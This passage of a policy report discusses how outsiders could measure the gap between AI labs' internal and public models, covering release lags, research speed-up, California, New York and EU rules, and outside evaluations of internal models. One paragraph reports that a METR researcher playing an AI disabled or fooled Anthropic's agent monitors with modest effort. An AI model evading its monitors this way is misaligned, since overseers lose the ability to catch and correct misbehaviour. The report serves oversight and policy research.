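| 7. Time between releases | The intervals get longer but research doesn't slow down | A larger model that takes longer to train, or a change in what the lab counts as a new model | Anyone |

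None of these signs shows a lab's motive, because a longer safety review can widen the gap as much as withholding a model to keep it from rivals.

### How well each sign works

The difference in test scores between internal and public models comes closest to measuring the capability gap, but only if the tests are hard enough. If an internal model scores 97%, its score can barely rise, so the public model will seem to catch up even if it is falling behind. Both models also need the same computing power for each question, because if a lab gives its internal model more, part of the difference will come from the extra computing.

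Brinton's comparison of Anthropic's internal and public models found that the gap averaged about five AECI points from late February to late September 2026. Repeating the comparison for the next seven months would give outsiders good evidence of whether the gap had grown.

A longer release lag is the next best sign, because faster progress doesn't by itself make a lab wait longer. But it is hard to decide when the lag starts. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how its staff used several early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, and how more of them took it up over time. He also reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, whereas counting from the end of pretraining gives seven.

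Starting dates for internal models may become even harder to determine. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep retraining an internal system without giving it distinct versions, because no customers need it to stay the same. The day most employees get access, which METR used at Anthropic, is a workable starting date even for models that are never sold.

Anthropic has at least one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and didn't plan to release it. The lag for Model 2 is best measured from when staff got it to when the public gets an equally good model. Assuming staff had it by 15 July, the date of the models in Anthropic's August risk report, the lag was at least seven weeks if Fable 5.1 matched it and almost 17 if only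 Fable 5.2 did. If neither did, the lag hasn't ended.

If a lab kept several models in a row unreleased, each well ahead of anything on sale for months, that would suggest it is saving its best work for itself. One unreleased model is much weaker evidence, because some models turn out to be too slow or expensive to sell, and a lab may put what it learned from them into its next product.

Restricted and weaker versions are easier for outsiders to notice. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing working attacks. Opus 4.8 is the model that answers Fable 5's blocked requests. If Anthropic kept improving Mythos and still sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 a year later, the gap in hacking ability would have grown, even if Fable remained as good as Mythos at everything else. That would be a reason to measure the gap separately for each kind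 of work.

Announcements about unreleased models are a less reliable sign because a lab chooses which results to publish, so their number mostly reflects how much the lab wants to publicize its work. A more useful measure would be how long it takes before a customer can get the same result from a public model with similar guidance and computing power. But a later model may have been trained on the published answer, so testers would need a new problem of similar difficulty.

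The last three signs are weak evidence about the gap on their own. Research speed-up is half of the calculation, but a lab that released every model immediately could have the same speed-up as one that released nothing. A lab that uses most of its computing power for research can still sell its best model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The share of computing power used to run unreleased models would be more informative. Time between releases comes last because a lab can release a model every month and still hold each one back for half a year.

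### An example in which the lag falls but the gap grows

Suppose a lab releases its models four months after its staff get them. On 1 January it cuts this lag to three months and its research doubles in speed. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap is the speed-up multiplied by the lag, so it grows from 1 × 4 = 4 months to 2 × 3 = 6 months.

The models soon start improving twice as fast, which puts the lab's staff further ahead of customers than before, even though customers get each model a month sooner. Customers would probably think the lab had become more generous.

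The growth also takes a while to appear. In the next table, one point equals one month of progress at the old pace, and the lab updates its public model continuously.

| Date | Best internal model | Public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 January | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 1 February | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 1 March | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| 1 April | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 May | 28 | 22 | 6 |

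The gap narrows at first, because customers get an extra month of progress at once while the faster research has only just begun. By 1 February, the gap is the same as it was in December. Someone who could test only the public model would see a small jump on 1 January, then three months of progress at the old pace. After research speeds up, a fair comparison therefore has to run for at least as long as the lag.

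The lab would have had to cut its lag to two months to keep the gap at four.

More frequent releases could further hide the change. Suppose the lab also started releasing a model every two months instead of every three. Customers would get new models more often, but the gap just before each release would have grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to ten.

### What California and New York require

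Neither California nor New York requires a lab to publish its release lag or to compare its internal models with its public ones. Both states have rules about internal use, but most of the information that labs report under them goes to officials.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to assess and manage the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of frontier models. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must give the state a summary of this risk every quarter and report serious incidents within 15 days. The summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test data, so the public learns little from them about any particular internal model. Officials may learn that a company considers its internal model safe without learning how far ahead of the public model it is.

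The law also leaves companies a lot of room to decide what to report. It doesn't define terms such as "extensively", which determine when internal use triggers a duty. It also doesn't specify how much a model must change between quarterly summaries before the company has to send an update. If research runs at twice its old speed, a lab makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six.

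New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law. It requires the same quarterly summaries and leaves the same terms undefined. It also requires developers to register, so the state knows whom to ask, and to report incidents within only 72 hours. But Kwon and Casper found that the act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. Those protections matter more for internal models than for public ones, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about the model and is willing to talk.

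Illinois has since passed a similar law, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the thinking behind these laws. Companies know most about their own technology, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and then checks what they say. Ziosi considers SB 53 a first step and says California still needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and an answer to AI that fully automates AI research.

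When Kwon and Casper studied the laws in January 2026, they found no independent way to verify what companies reported in either state. California has since enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither necessarily gives outsiders the figures they would need to measure the gap.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California dated 18 November, sets out recommendations for compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also require transparency about automated AI research and let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. They are not law, but if lawmakers adopted the testing rule, independent testers could have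 scores for the same model before and after its release. The public would see those scores only if the law required it.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

European regulators also get their most detailed information about models that companies sell. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice gives signatories a way to comply. The Code requires a detailed Model Report when a company puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say the main document for an internal model is the company's safety and security framework, which describes the company's general approach. But companies must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life.

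The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But according to Pistillo, who also helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, it is still an open question whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

Several parts of the Act could apply to such a model. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and systems whose output people use there. Under the last provision, the Act might apply to a lab in California if code written by its internal model ran in a product sold in Germany.

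A lab could argue that a model which only helps build other models is exempt from the EU AI Act under Article 2(6), Article 2(8) or both. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

Kwon and Casper consider the first exception narrow because it covers only systems made solely for research. A model that also answers staff emails or writes code for a commercial product would have a weak claim to it, as would a model the lab had always intended to sell.

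The exception may therefore most help a lab that builds a model purely for AI research and never sells it, which is the case that worries people most. Such a lab would still have to show that making a better commercial product counts as scientific research. Pistillo thinks the articles can be read as complementing one another, so the exceptions needn't cancel the rules that apply the Act to internal systems. Until courts or regulators settle the matter, outsiders can't count on the Act to reveal an internal model.

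Officials need information about internal models to know what to investigate, but they may not be able to get it until they start investigating. The proposed federal AI risk evaluation law would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would still need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before they can sell a drug.

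### Outside checks of internal models

Outside evaluators can see things that the law doesn't make companies disclose, but they usually need the companies' permission. The widest such check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the month from 16 February and looked at the risk that AI agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm.

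*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary, says the companies also let METR read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning models write before they answer. METR surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work. It gave each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the public report.

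METR designed the pilot to study safety, but the same access would be enough to measure the gap. An evaluator could give each company's best internal and public models identical tests on the same day and publish only the difference in scores. Outsiders would then know how far behind they were without learning how the models were trained.

Working inside a company can also reveal problems that its documents don't mention. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of an AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

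#### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the public version put the research speed-up at less than twofold. METR also read a private version and saw much other internal data.

In the private version, Anthropic was less certain that the speed-up was below two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also said it was plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

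The public statement was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader couldn't have worked out the gap from it. A speed-up of less than two times could mean 1.3 times or 1.97 times. With a two-month lag, the gap would be 2.6 months of progress at the old pace in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR's view that these models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold came out only on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If research was running at twice its old speed, Anthropic had by then made as much progress as would previously have taken more than seven months.

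#### How much evaluators can publish

Anthropic seems more willing to let outsiders discuss safety than research speed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but redacted nothing. Anthropic did remove most of the evidence METR found most informative from the separate assessment of its research speed.

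The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had much less confidential data to give away. The Frontier Risk Report is a better comparison, because METR also had access to internal models and confidential information for it. Yet METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Labs will probably be most secretive about the figures outsiders need to calculate the gap, since those figures could also help rivals.

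An evaluator can still improve the evidence even if it cannot publish all of it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but judged that the report did not adequately support it. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR asked for better staff surveys and measures that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic's private report contained the figures behind the 1.97 estimate.

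Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern Anthropic is authorised to request an external review of the risk report but had not done so. In November, Mowshowitz also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could give lawmakers the unredacted findings without revealing them to competitors, but the public would have to rely on what the lawmakers chose to disclose.

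### What CSET recommends

*When AI Builds AI*, the report on the July 2025 Georgetown workshop, recommends collecting better evidence before the problem becomes urgent. Participants from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society disagreed about whether research automation would lead to rapid acceleration or soon level off, but broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues warn that this acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world.

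They recommend tracking three kinds of evidence:

- general measures of what AI can do
- tests of the specific skills used in AI research
- signs of how far automation has got inside the companies

Outsiders can collect much of the first two by testing public models. They mostly lack the third, which depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically, developing new ones, and introducing carefully designed transparency rules. They found that the early disclosure laws didn't focus on research automation. California's November proposals would begin to change that.

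Toner and colleagues also caution that better data may not settle where AI research is heading. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how research works, so both may be able to explain the same data. This is less of a problem for measuring the gap, because people who disagree about what AI will do in 2028 can still agree on how far today's best internal model is ahead of the public one.

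That measurement wouldn't require a lab to reveal its methods. The lab could publish the date when most staff got each important model, the date when the public got one as good, and both models' scores on a fixed set of tests. The scores might give away something about a model before its launch, so the lab could publish them a few months late. Dates are less sensitive, and Anthropic has already published the date when its staff got Mythos Preview.
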